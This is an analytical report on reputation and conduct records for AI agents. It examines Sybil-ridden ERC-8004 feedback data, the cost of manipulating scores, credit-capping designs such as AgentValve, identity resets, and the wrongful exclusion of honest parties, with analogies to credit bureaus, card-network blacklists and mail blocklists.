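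### What the ERC-8004 registries contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback entry on three blockchains, from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
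| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Entries with no proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one entry | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Entries from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once those entries are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The abstract describes the services in the second row as live, but the count covers any agent that declares one, whether or not it responds.

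Most agents have no reviews. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no reviewer by 9 June. Almost none of the reviews that do exist include evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent a digital-dollar payment of the type that agents commonly use, and that these reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the others may still have been real customers who used a free service or paid in another way.

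By September there was much more feedback, but it still came from few sources. The updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 530,266 registrations and 505,567 feedback entries on 16 blockchains as of 1 September 2026. Only 21,872 addresses had written the feedback, an average of 23 entries each. On BNB Smart Chain, the number of registered agents had more than tripled since May, but feedback had grown by fewer than 200 entries. On Gnosis, a smaller blockchain, one address had written every entry.

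### How many flagged reviewers are innocent

Xiong and colleagues flag reviewers by where their money came from. A new address needs currency to pay fees, so someone has to fund it. The method treats two reviewers as one group if their first funds came from the same address, either directly or through intermediaries.

Linking accounts funded from the same address could easily catch innocent people. Customers who withdraw currency from an exchange often receive it from the exchange's own address, so two strangers may appear to have the same backer. Xiong and colleagues leave out money that came from smart contracts but don't mention leaving out exchanges. A platform that gives each new user a wallet with some starting money would cause the same problem.

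Most of the feedback on BNB Smart Chain can't be explained as the work of genuine customers. A single address funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 entries, about three quarters of the total. They gave a score of exactly 70 in 73% of those entries and posted 6,295 of them within 24 hours.

The evidence from Ethereum is weaker. One group of nine reviewers looks suspicious, since they wrote 90 entries about three agents and gave a score of 100 in 89% of them. But flagged reviewers on Ethereum wrote fewer than three entries each on average, while the others wrote about eleven. Both disposable fake accounts and ordinary customers who happened to use the same exchange would produce that pattern.

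On Base, 770 entries cite a payment, and at least 669 of them point to a completed one. Yet the method flagged 713 of the 770, the same rate as for entries with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a reviewer's own claim to have paid proves nothing. The reviewers may have paid accomplices or cited other people's payments. But nearly all the 669 payments were made through one commerce platform, so some of the flagged reviewers could be real customers whose wallets share a source of funds.

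The method also misses some likely fakes. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then made no further transactions. Because the method ignores money from smart contracts, it wouldn't have grouped these wallets together.

The figures for BNB Smart Chain are probably close to the truth, but the share of flagged reviewers on Ethereum could be much too high. Even if every flag were wrong, the reviews would still lack evidence and cost little to write.

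### The price of changing a score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and somebody wants to move the average to t. If ratings have no upper or lower limit, a single rating is enough, and its value has to be

(n + 1)·t − n·m.

If an agent has 20 ratings that average 80, a single new rating of 290 (21 × 90 − 20 × 80) would raise its average to 90. ERC-8004 would accept this rating, because its limit is a 39-digit number. The most-reviewed agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

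If no rating can be higher than c, the attacker needs several top ratings to raise the average. The number is

n·(t − m) / (c − t),

rounded up. With a maximum of 100, the same agent needs 20 × 10 / 10, or 20 top ratings. On Base, they would cost about 5 cents in total.

Lowering a score takes even fewer false reports than raising it. An agent with a score of 80 is 20 points below the maximum but 80 points above zero, so a rating of zero moves the average much further than a rating of 100 does. The table shows the number of false reports needed to raise or lower the score by ten points. For the median, it assumes that all 20 existing ratings are exactly 80.

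| How the score is calculated | To raise it from 80 to 90 | To lower it from 80 to 70 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no limits | One rating of 290 | One rating of −130 |
| Average, ratings from 0 to 100 | 20 ratings of 100 | 3 ratings of 0 |
| Median, ratings from 0 to 100 | 20 ratings of 100 | 20 ratings of 0 |

Xiong and colleagues recommend a median, or an average that leaves out the extremes. The table shows that a median protects well against a few false accusations, but in this example it gives no added protection against false praise. It also fails once there are as many fake ratings as real ones, and most agents have very few real ratings. With ratings capped at 100, a single top rating would lift the typical agent on each blockchain to 90.

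An attacker could carry out Cheng and Friedman's attack on Base by copying all 122,798 feedback entries. At the median cost per entry, this would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the fake agents.

These calculations assume that readers count every client's rating. A reader who counts only ratings from clients it knows is much harder to fool, but Xiong and colleagues report that the services meant to rate the reviewers don't yet exist.

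So far there has been little money to steal. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. Much of the fake activity may have other motives. Shen and colleagues think that many registrations come from people who open large numbers of wallets in the hope of receiving free tokens. Even careless automated reviews can harm honest agents. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged ones had lowered the typical score by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and raised it by 11 on Ethereum. The largest group tends to give scores of 70, which would lower a good agent's average even if no one had complained about it.

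### AgentValve, which limits the loss

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) proposes a way to limit what Sybil identities can steal without having to detect them. In this system, each party extends a limited amount of credit to others. A client can pay an agent only if enough credit leads from the client to that agent, directly or through intermediaries. The money goes straight to the agent, and the credit only determines whether the payment is allowed.

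Suppose three honest firms have each extended $10 of credit to members of an attacker's cluster. Any payment from an honest client into the cluster has to use at least one of those three links. When a smart contract approves a payment, it reserves the credit along the path so no other payment can use it at the same time. Honest clients can therefore have a total of at most $30 at risk at any moment. The attacker can add ten thousand identities and have them extend millions in credit to each other, but that doesn't increase the credit on the three links.

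The reservation is essential. Without it, a score based on flows of trust would still limit each fake identity to $30, but a thousand identities could each collect $30 from different clients.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities, in a network built from real Ethereum payments and in an artificial one. They compared AgentValve with two simpler policies that allow larger payments to agents with more positive reviews or more reported sales. With AgentValve, the possible loss stayed at the limit. Under both simpler policies, it grew in proportion to the number of identities, which in the example would mean $300,000 instead of $30.

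After each job, positive feedback from the client releases the reserved credit and creates a direct link from the client to the agent, worth as much as the payment. Neutral feedback only releases the credit, and negative feedback destroys it.

An attacker can pose as a client, pay through honest intermediaries and then complain, which destroys credit between honest parties. The damage is limited, because the attacker has no credit with honest parties until it has paid some of them and left positive feedback. If paths have at most six links, each dollar the attacker has paid honest parties can destroy at most $5 of credit between them. But the attacker may have received something useful for that dollar, or a refund, so the attack could cost less than it seems.

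The $30 limit also only caps what a cluster can steal at any one time. A cluster that serves its customers honestly for a while earns more credit and can steal more later. If a client doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, AgentValve treats the silence as neutral and releases the credit, so the cluster can take the same $30 again. This is a serious weakness for offences such as data leaks, which may take weeks to discover. AgentValve also would not have helped the printer-parts shop, because it protects clients who pay for a service, not sellers who ship goods.

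Honest newcomers bear much of the cost of keeping out false reports. A new agent that wants $10 of credit, so that its first customers can pay it, must pay a non-refundable $10 fee. The fee stops attackers from getting free credit for thousands of fake agents, but an honest agent can recover it only from later business.

AgentValve would also block many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of at most about $12 in the network built from Ethereum data. In 44 cases there wasn't enough credit between the two parties, and even on the most generous settings only 50 payments went through. The same settings allowed every payment in a larger and denser artificial network. The system would therefore work worst in a young market, where few parties have dealt with each other.

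Approving a payment over a direct link costs roughly 4 to 21 cents at Ethereum's prices. That fee is reasonable for a $400 order, but Shen and colleagues found that the median payment in one system for agents on Base was about a tenth of a cent. Cheaper blockchains would reduce the fee, though probably not enough for payments that small.

### Proof of payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every feedback entry point to a real payment or task, which the contract would verify. This rule would have kept out nearly all the entries they found, but an attacker who knows it can pay its own agent and get the money back.

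Some transfers between agents' payment addresses already inflate payment totals. Shen and colleagues found that on 4 December 2025, $9,997 moved through a chain of addresses on Base, splitting in half at each step. At least 42% of that day's $103,687 in payments was the same money counted more than once. Counting only large payments wouldn't help much, since an attacker can send the same large sum around many times. A payment company that takes a cut would make this more expensive. At 3%, for example, $1,000 of fake sales would cost the attacker $30.

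The rule would also exclude some real victims. Hugging Face had no payment from the agents that broke into its systems. The printer-parts shop could show a payment that the buyer later reversed, but the payment record alone wouldn't prove that the parcel had arrived.

### Deposits

Another remedy is to make reporters put down a deposit, which they lose if somebody disproves the report. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the cost of changing a score should rise with the value that depends on it.

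A deposit large enough to deter liars will also deter honest reporters. Suppose that a false accusation is worth $20 to a competitor, and that an arbitrator exposes half of all false reports. The deposit must then be more than $40 to deter the competitor. If the arbitrator also wrongly rejects one honest report in twenty, an honest shop loses an average of about $2 per report, while other shops get most of the benefit of the report. The registry could pay a reward for upheld reports, but that would give people a new reason to make false accusations.

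### Verified reporters

A registry could also accept reports only from parties whose identity somebody has checked, but it would then need to limit how much each party can influence a score. Shen and colleagues found two patterns of mass registration that show why both measures are necessary. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 addresses registered about 1.2 agents each, so a limit per address would achieve little. On Avalanche, another blockchain, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each, and confirming that 54 different people owned the addresses wouldn't have reduced that average.

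On Base, Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer who had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They recommend limiting reviews per principal instead of per address, which requires a reliable way to tell which addresses belong to the same principal. Grouping addresses by the source of their funds could provide a rough answer, but strangers who use the same exchange would then be treated as one principal.

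A bureau can keep out false reports more easily, because it knows its members and can expel one that lies. Members can also be held liable in court, unlike anonymous addresses. A transparency log can help by preserving each signed report, so that a member can't later deny having made it.

Verifying identities still doesn't stop a real company from lying about a competitor's agent, and a score that starts from trusted parties doesn't either if the company is one of them. Its accusation may do more damage than many anonymous ones, because readers have good reason to take it seriously. To catch the lie, someone has to examine the evidence from both sides, as the judge at the medieval fair did before recording an unpaid judgment.

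## Whether a bad record can be shed

The operator of the agent that kept $400 of printer parts can escape the shop's report without disputing it, by dropping the agent's identifier and coming back the next day under a new one. This is called an identity reset, or whitewashing, and it works even when the record is accurate.

Under the beta rule, an agent with two good dealings and eight bad ones has a rating of 0.25, while a stranger has 0.5, so the agent can double its rating by taking a new identity. A relying party can remove this incentive by giving strangers a lower rating. If it starts every agent with nine imaginary bad dealings instead of one, a stranger has a rating of 0.1 and the agent with the bad record has 0.15. A new identity would then lower the agent's rating, but an honest newcomer would need eight good dealings in a row to reach 0.5.

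### Why honest newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that a loss of this kind is unavoidable when new names are free. In its model, random pairs of players play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, as in an ideal public registry. After each round, some players leave and an equal number of newcomers replace them.

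If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by cheating only those who misbehaved in the previous round. If new names are free, an offender escapes this punishment by returning as a newcomer. All players could instead stop cooperating after any offence, but that would be as fragile as Kandori's scheme.

Friedman and Resnick found that a convention they call "paying your dues" still works when players can change their names. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it. An offender who takes a new name is treated as a newcomer again, which cancels the gain from cheating. Over a lifetime, the average player loses about half of what one cooperative round is worth. That is 0.5% of the total for players who stay for 100 rounds on average, but 11% for those who stay for five, so the proportional loss would be greatest in a market of short-lived agents.

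No other convention does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must expect to earn more than newcomers, or they would gain by cheating and starting again as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans, because then somebody benefits. By this reasoning, a new agent should offer its first customers a discount. Limiting it to small deals at first would waste more, because nobody gains from the larger deals that don't happen.

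Friedman and Resnick's remedy is to give each person one pseudonym that they can't replace. An intermediary issues it for a particular "arena", such as one auction site.

1. The person creates a new cryptographic key, disguises it with a random number and signs the request under their real identity.
2. The intermediary checks that this person has no pseudonym in the arena yet, and signs the disguised key without seeing what it is.
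3. The person removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, and the key becomes the pseudonym.

The intermediary knows who has a permanent pseudonym but not which pseudonym belongs to whom. People may still use names they can replace, but others can reasonably distrust anyone who does, since an honest player has no reason to avoid a permanent one. Newcomers with a permanent pseudonym don't have to accept worse treatment until they have built a reputation.

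People can still evade the limit by borrowing someone else's identity, and an offender can move to an arena that keeps separate records. With AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the principal, so all of a principal's agents in an arena would share one record.

### What a restart does to the deterrent

In the earlier example, with v = $1 and δ = 0.99, a record that everyone shares deters thefts of up to $99, but only if an offender can never return. Now suppose that the offender can restart free and loses only ten rounds of income while it finds new customers. The limit falls to

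v·(δ + δ² + … + δ¹⁰) = v·δ·(1 − δ¹⁰)/(1 − δ) = $9.47.

A theft of $20 would leave this agent $10.53 better off, and it could steal again once it had recovered.

| Rounds of income lost after a restart | Largest theft deterred |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $0.99 |
| 10 | $9.47 |
| 50 | $39.10 |
| 100 | $62.76 |
| All future rounds | $99 |

A longer wait strengthens the deterrent, but honest newcomers must wait too. If every new agent must go 100 rounds without income, an honest agent with only 50 rounds of work to offer will never earn anything.

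### When a good reputation makes theft more tempting

So far the size of the theft has not depended on the agent's reputation. In practice, clients entrust more money to an agent with a good record, so it can steal more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model this problem in *Tempting the Agent*.

They describe a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level measures how good the ratings are, and the maturity measures how much recent evidence supports them. In their numerical examples, the amount of business an agent attracts is the square root of the product of level and maturity. An agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of only 0.04 therefore gets a fifth of the maximum.

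In each round, the agent either works honestly or betrays its clients. If it works honestly, it earns a fee and chooses how much to spend on quality, and this spending improves its later ratings. If it betrays its clients, it immediately takes a large share of their money, then pays a restart cost and continues with a damaged reputation, under either a new name or the old one.

The model also allows for a stake, a deposit proportional to the agent's business that it loses if it betrays anyone. The table applies one set of the paper's parameters to a market where the most trusted agent handles $1,000 a round. The fee is 6%, a betrayal takes 70%, restarting costs $50, and a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. The table uses the simplest version of the model, where reputations barely change, so a restarted agent handles only $10 a round from then on.

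| Business per round | Stake | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing once and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | None | $180 | $165 |
| $1,000 | None | $600 | $655 |
| $300 | 10% | $171 | $135 |
| $1,000 | 10% | $570 | $555 |

Without a stake, the smaller agent stays honest and the larger one steals. The larger agent steals even though it can never rebuild its business, because the theft brings in $700 immediately and a lifetime of fees is worth only $600. More generally, without a stake, temptation grows with reputation when the share that an agent can steal exceeds f/(1 − β), where f is the fee and β is the present value of a dollar in the next round. If β were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the same 6% fee would be worth 120% of a round's business over time, and a better reputation would make the agent more honest.

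A 10% stake is enough to keep both agents honest. It costs the larger one $3 a round, because the money could have earned 3% elsewhere. The stake also makes extra business less profitable, so honest agents spend less on quality. If the money could earn more than 1 − β per round elsewhere (10% here), a larger stake can increase a busy agent's temptation to steal. In the simplest version of the model, though, this never causes an honest agent to start stealing.

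A small stake deters only operators who care about future income. An operator who plans to disappear after a single theft would compare $700 with one round's fee, and only a stake of about $660 would stop them.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer on a grid of 300 levels and 300 maturities. Betrayal was generally worthwhile in fewer of these states when the stake was larger, when the agent was more patient, or when the offender had to start again under a new name instead of keeping the old one. Keeping the old name can be better for the offender because one bad rating makes little difference to a long record. Operators who can choose will take whichever option hurts them less, so a registry has to make resets a serious disadvantage and also keep serious offences from disappearing into an average.

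These results come from a model, not from field data, and Gatta and colleagues chose its parameters for illustration. Clients in the model can't respond to the risk, but real clients might refuse to entrust $1,000 to an agent that earns $60 by staying honest.

### What copies and successors inherit

Operators also copy, upgrade and sell agents for ordinary reasons, and each time a record-keeper has to decide what happens to the old record. The table shows what can go wrong at each level where the record-keeper might attach it.

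| Case | Instance | Deployed agent | Provider | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied agent | Deleting one copy sheds the offence | One good record can support many thefts at once | Other customers share the blame | The principal's unrelated agents share the blame |
| Model upgrade | Every restart clears the record | Clients trust a new model for the old one's work | One customer's upgrade affects the rest | A flaw in the old model counts against its replacement |
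| Sold identity | The next restart clears the record | The buyer gets trust it didn't earn | The record doesn't show the change of owner | An unchanged agent starts from nothing |
| A thousand agents from one provider | Each record is too short to show a shared fault | Most records still look clean | One swindler harms every other customer | Reports of a shared fault end up on separate records |

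Copies that one operator runs for the same purpose should share the deployed agent's record. Arbel and colleagues illustrate why with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's offences won't deter Betty. But if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Copies working for one operator are like the twins in the second case.

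Copies run by the same operator should also share a limit on how much money they can have at risk. Otherwise an operator could build a good record with one agent, make a thousand copies and have each steal $5 in the same minute. The operator would gain $5,000 and lose a record worth $99. Copies that go to different operators need separate records from then on, with a link to their common past. That past becomes less informative with time because, as *Agent Identity Fork* (ClawSouls, 2026) points out, copies develop different memories and preferences.

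After a model upgrade, each earlier offence should count against whatever caused it. An unpaid bill should count against the principal, whichever model placed the order, while a data leak that happened because the model was easy to fool should count against the old version of the deployed agent. Since the relying party often can't tell which was the cause, a sensible default is to carry offences over until the principal shows that the upgrade fixed the problem.

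An agent's past good conduct should count for less after an update, because Kang and colleagues found that some model swaps change how well an agent follows its rules. If an agent with eight good dealings keeps credit for a quarter of them, its beta rating drops from 0.90 to 0.75. The reduction shouldn't be this large for every update, or operators will put off installing security fixes.

When someone sells an identity, the seller's record should stay with the seller as principal, and the registry should show the sale date. Under ERC-8004, the record instead transfers with the identity number, which gives offenders another cheap way to shed a bad record. If a number with a good record costs $5, an offender can buy one instead of waiting ten rounds, and the largest theft deterred drops from $9.47 to about $5.

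*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a central identity that its owner can't transfer. Penalties stay on that identity even if the owner disconnects the account that earned them. An owner could still sell the identity privately by handing over its secret key. Banning transfers also removes an incentive. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis, which found that owners who can sell their names have a reason to behave well until they leave the market.

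If a thousand customers rent agents from one provider, each customer's instructions and unpaid bills belong on that customer's record as principal, while faults in the shared software belong on the provider's. If every agent leaks data as rarely as the one in the earlier example, about 905 of the thousand will still have clean records after 20 dealings each, but the provider's record will show around 100 leaks. The provider's record should also cover how quickly it stops customers who misuse agents, because it controls that.

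### What can make a reset expensive

A record about a principal lasts only if the principal can't easily switch to a new identity. An anchor is something scarce or expensive that ties an identifier to its holder. The main candidates are legal identity, deposits and hardware keys.

Of the three, only legal identity lets a victim sue for more than the offender has deposited. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, argues that existing systems authenticate the software but not the human who authorised it. Arbel and colleagues would link agents to people through an "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable people own. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, and a court could take its assets, including the computing power its agents need.

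An owner could still abandon one A-corp and set up another, though Arbel and colleagues note that this is far harder than starting a new copy of an agent. The record would therefore have to follow the owner as well, but they warn that some principals will be abroad, dead or unable to pay.

A deposit can discourage agents from shedding a bad record without requiring anyone's legal name. Friedman and Resnick show why a flat entry fee is a bad form of deposit. If the fee matters a hundred times less to a rich player than to a poor one, a fee large enough to deter the rich player would cost the poor one more than they could ever earn in the market. A stake that grows with the agent's business is easier on newcomers, but somebody has to decide when an agent loses it, which isn't necessary with a fee.

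With hardware keys, each new identity requires another physical device. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry in which an approved security chip or token can only ever support one identity. An identity can have backup devices, but an agent that loses its only device permanently loses control of its identity. The registry doesn't store reports of conduct, so other services would have to link those reports to its identifiers.

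If a token cost $50, having to buy another after each offence would raise the limit in the earlier example from $9.47 to about $59. That cost wouldn't stop a company with a thousand spare laptops, each with its own chip. Agents on rented cloud servers can register too, but Drake doesn't claim that their keys are scarce, because a cloud operator can create as many as it likes.

| Anchor | What a reset requires | Who can still manage it | Which honest parties it burdens |
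|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | A new company or a borrowed identity | Owners of shell companies | People who can't prove their identity or need to hide it |
| Deposit | Losing the deposit and paying another | Wealthy operators, if the deposit is small | Operators with little spare cash |
| Hardware key | Another approved device | Anyone with many devices | Buyers of used devices that somebody has already registered |

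Without an anchor, a record can still reward good conduct. An agent with 500 good dealings has a lot to lose by starting again under a new name, and a shop that relies on local memory can limit its losses by giving strangers only small orders. But an offender can abandon its name, and a bureau or public registry then can't connect it to its bad conduct. A transparency log would preserve the offence only under the old name.

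None of these designs can then deter a theft worth more than the cost of starting again. AgentValve avoids this problem by capping losses, but its fee for newcomers is another form of dues. Dues alone could probably be enough in a market for $4 orders, but for $4,000 orders a shop would want either a principal it can sue or a deposit of about $4,000.

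## Who is wrongly shut out

Measures that stop offenders from getting rid of a bad record also stop innocent principals from getting rid of a mistaken one. Because most agents are presumably honest, even a fairly accurate record can flag more innocent agents than offenders.

### Two innocent agents for every guilty one

Suppose a registry covers a million agents, and 1% of them are bad. Its test for misconduct catches 95% of the bad agents and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

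| | Bad agents | Honest agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |

The test is right about 98% of agents, yet about 68% of the agents it flags are innocent. Shops would still have good reason to refuse flagged agents, because each has a 32% chance of being bad, compared with 1% for an agent picked at random. If an honest deal earns a shop $1, it should refuse flagged agents whenever a bad deal would cost it more than about $2.

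The harm to an innocent agent depends on how many shops see the flag. In the earlier example, an agent loses 99 cents of future business if a partner it meets once in 100 deals wrongly drops it, and $99 if everyone does. For 19,800 innocent agents, the total loss is about $20,000 in the first case and $2 million in the second.

This comparison is a little unfair to sharing, because without a shared test each of the 100 shops would run its own and make its own mistakes. The average honest agent would lose two of its 100 customers, and the losses would again total about $2 million. But those losses would be spread across many agents, whereas a shared flag takes away every customer from one honest agent in fifty. That agent then can't add any good dealings to its record, while an agent that loses two customers can still prove itself to the other 98.

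Sharing does much more damage if shops treat any single report as decisive. With 100 shops testing independently, 87% of honest agents would be falsely flagged at least once. Sharing helps if shops instead wait for a second, independent finding. Two such tests would both flag 9,025 bad agents and 396 honest ones, so about 4% of the agents flagged twice would be innocent. The findings have to be independent because shops that buy the same fraud score will all repeat its mistakes.

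### Mistakes in credit reports

The 2% error rate is invented, but real figures exist for credit bureaus. For a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recruited 1,001 people who matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped each of them look for errors in their reports from the three big bureaus, 2,968 reports in all. Participants then disputed the errors, and the company behind the FICO credit score recalculated their scores.

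One in five people had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute. Most of these errors did little harm, and only one person in 250 saw a score change by more than 100 points. But 5% of people had errors that could have made a loan or insurance more expensive. This is higher than the invented 2%, but each person had three reports in which such an error could appear.

Newer surveys give higher figures but rely on people's own accounts. In February 2024, more than 4,000 volunteers checked their reports for Consumer Reports' *Almost half of participants in Credit Checkup study find errors*. Of those who got a report, 44% found a mistake and 27% found one in the account information, such as a debt that wasn't theirs. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer. Which?'s *Credit reports mistakes widespread* describes a representative British survey of 4,193 people from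 July 2024. Only a quarter of the public had checked their credit report in the past five years, and 32% of those who had checked found a mistake.

Complaints are a poor guide to the number of errors. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). One person can complain about up to four companies at once, and the CFPB attributes part of the growth in complaints to credit repair firms and AI agents. Across all financial products, companies returned about 470,000 complaints because they suspected fraud, and one credit bureau made more than 90% of those returns.

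A flood of complaints also makes it harder to get a real error fixed. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share wording, so honest people who ask the same chatbot to write their complaints may be rejected too. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* describes how the CFPB changed its portal in July 2026, partly to remind people to take a dispute to the credit bureau first. Principals would surely use AI to contest reports about their agents, so a conduct record would likely have the same problem.

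### The card industry's list of terminated merchants

The closest existing model for a shared list of bad agents may be MATCH, Mastercard's database of merchants that have lost the right to take card payments. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires acquirers, the companies that process card payments for merchants, to search MATCH before they sign a merchant. When a relationship ends, the acquirer must add the merchant to MATCH within five days if it has "reason to believe" that one of Mastercard's grounds for listing applies.

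Some of the grounds for listing a business on MATCH are crimes, such as processing illegal transactions. Others are failures or misfortunes, including insolvency, a data breach and non-compliance with security standards. MATCH also lists businesses that a criminal opened under somebody else's name, and Mastercard warns that the person whose name was used may not know. Searches cover owners as well as firms and return names that sound alike, such as "Lee" and "Leigh", so the acquirer has to check whether a result is the right person or firm.

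Mastercard presents MATCH as a source of information and expressly allows acquirers to sign a listed merchant. But according to Stripe's *Terminated merchant files*, most payment processors automatically reject listed businesses and owners. The same would probably happen with AI agents, since refusing everyone on a list is easy to automate.

A small firm can meet the threshold for MATCH quite easily. Stripe gives the example of a business with 125 Mastercard sales in a month and six chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) worth $6,250. If its acquirer then drops it, the business goes on the list, even if it later wins all six disputes. Visa's equivalent list, VMSS, requires at least 1,000 disputes in a month as well as a high dispute rate.

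A minimum count protects small firms from bad luck. Suppose the only threshold were a chargeback rate of 1.5%, and an honest firm's true rate were 1%. With 100 sales a month, the firm would exceed the threshold about one month in four. With 10,000 sales, it would almost never do so. But a small swindler can also stay below a minimum count.

A MATCH listing lasts five years. Mastercard removes one early only if the acquirer made a mistake, or if the listing was for poor security and the merchant has since met the standard. A merchant that has brought its chargebacks under control still has to wait out the five years. Acquirers must answer a removal request within 30 days, but the request goes to the same acquirer that listed the merchant.

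In a case decided by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-6127573*, Barclays dropped a company as a customer in December 2021 and listed it on MATCH. The company found out about the listing only in February 2024, after several providers had rejected it. Barclays reviewed the listing, kept it and declined to explain why. The ombudsman found that Barclays could reasonably drop the customer but hadn't justified the listing, which needed stronger grounds because it could do far more harm. Barclays had to arrange the removal but owed no compensation, since the company couldn't prove how much business it had lost because of the listing.

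The other company had attempted one test transaction with Worldpay, a payment firm, and then declined to answer questions about it. Worldpay reported the company to VMSS. In *DRN-5631811*, the Financial Ombudsman Service ruled that Worldpay didn't have to say why it had reported the company. Worldpay removed the entry after a complaint and had to pay £500. Both companies had to discover their listings themselves before they could challenge them, though two cases are too few to show how often such listings are wrong.

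### Mail servers with bad neighbours

Small mail servers have a similar problem with spam blocklists, which are shared lists of internet addresses that mail providers distrust. A reader of LWN (2025), a Linux news site, explained in a comment that some lists mark whole ranges of addresses that internet companies assign to their customers. Mail providers often assume that malware sent any mail from those addresses. In the FreeBSD forum thread *choose MTA*, one operator had rented the same address for more than two years and still couldn't get it off a blocklist. The list's owner ignored the operator's appeals but kept sending advertisements for its security services.

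These anecdotes don't show how common such errors are. There is better evidence on how blocking one offender can affect others. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of the blocklisted addresses in its data hosted only one web domain. The rest hosted several, so anyone who blocks such an address because of one domain also blocks the others. A report that names an agent's model or provider would similarly spread the blame to other agents that share it.

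A list with a stricter test for flagging agents wrongly flags fewer honest ones but misses more bad ones. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) tested malware blocklists on networks with more than 100,000 machines and found that the lists tend to avoid false alarms but miss much malicious traffic. In the million-agent example, a stricter test might catch only 60% of bad agents but wrongly flag just 0.1% of honest ones. About 14% of flagged agents would then be innocent, and 4,000 bad agents would go undetected.

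### Agents with no record

Honest agents can also be shut out because nobody has reported on them. If every shop requires a beta rating of 0.9, a new agent needs eight good dealings to qualify but can't get the first one. OB-David found that about 95% of registered agents on Ethereum had no reviewer, so requiring even one review would exclude nearly all of them.

Newcomers face distrust because a new name may hide an old offender. A large firm can offset this distrust by pointing to its legal identity or putting down a deposit. A hobbyist who runs an open-source agent on a home computer may be unable to do either, and has no provider to vouch for the agent.

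*Microsoft's outlook.com servers and the art of delivering mails to them* notes that Microsoft openly treats new addresses with suspicion, which causes trouble for small businesses that run their own mail servers. Fenollosa, who gave up after 23 years of self-hosting, says the usual advice from experienced administrators is "Stop self-hosting your email" and pay a provider. Developers of agents could likewise pay to use a large provider's reputation, but open-source software would lose one of its main attractions if only a few companies could run it and have it accepted.

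### Wrongful exclusion without a shared list

Private records can also do harm. In May 2026, Microsoft's email service, Outlook, began refusing messages from the server of a small community platform. In Tolenaar's *IP 208.122.213.26 blocked S3150* (2026), the platform reports that its server passed the standard authentication checks. It says it used Microsoft's removal form several times over a week but never received the confirmation email. In *EMail server gets blocked by Microsoft*, a reply on a network operators' mailing list, Fallen (2021) calls the company's system a black box with hardly anyone to contact.

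A private record can harm an agent nearly as much as a shared one if the record's owner handles enough of the agent's business. In the deterrence example, an agent can lose $49.50 if a partner that handles half its business wrongly drops it, which is half of what it would lose from a universal ban.

Local mistakes are also harder to find and correct. A principal can ask a bureau for its file, but a shop that turns an agent away usually doesn't have to explain why. If the refusal came from an automated score, the shop may not know the reason either. Someone with a false entry at a bureau has one record to correct, while someone misjudged separately by forty shops has to persuade them all. For an honest principal, this is probably the best argument for a shared record.

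### What happens when lenders forget

Deleting old entries would give another chance to agents that were wrongly listed or have since reformed. Several countries have changed how long credit bureaus keep negative information, which has let economists measure the effects.

Bos and Nakamura's *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (2014) examines a change in Sweden that cut the time default records were kept from an average of three and a half years to exactly three. Banks tightened their lending standards, and borrowers whose records disappeared sooner defaulted more often. But these borrowers also got more credit overall, and total defaults didn't increase, so the shorter period may have been better. In another version of the paper, fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years of the deletion. Either most of the old records flagged people who would have repaid anyway, or the fresh start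 encouraged those people to try harder.

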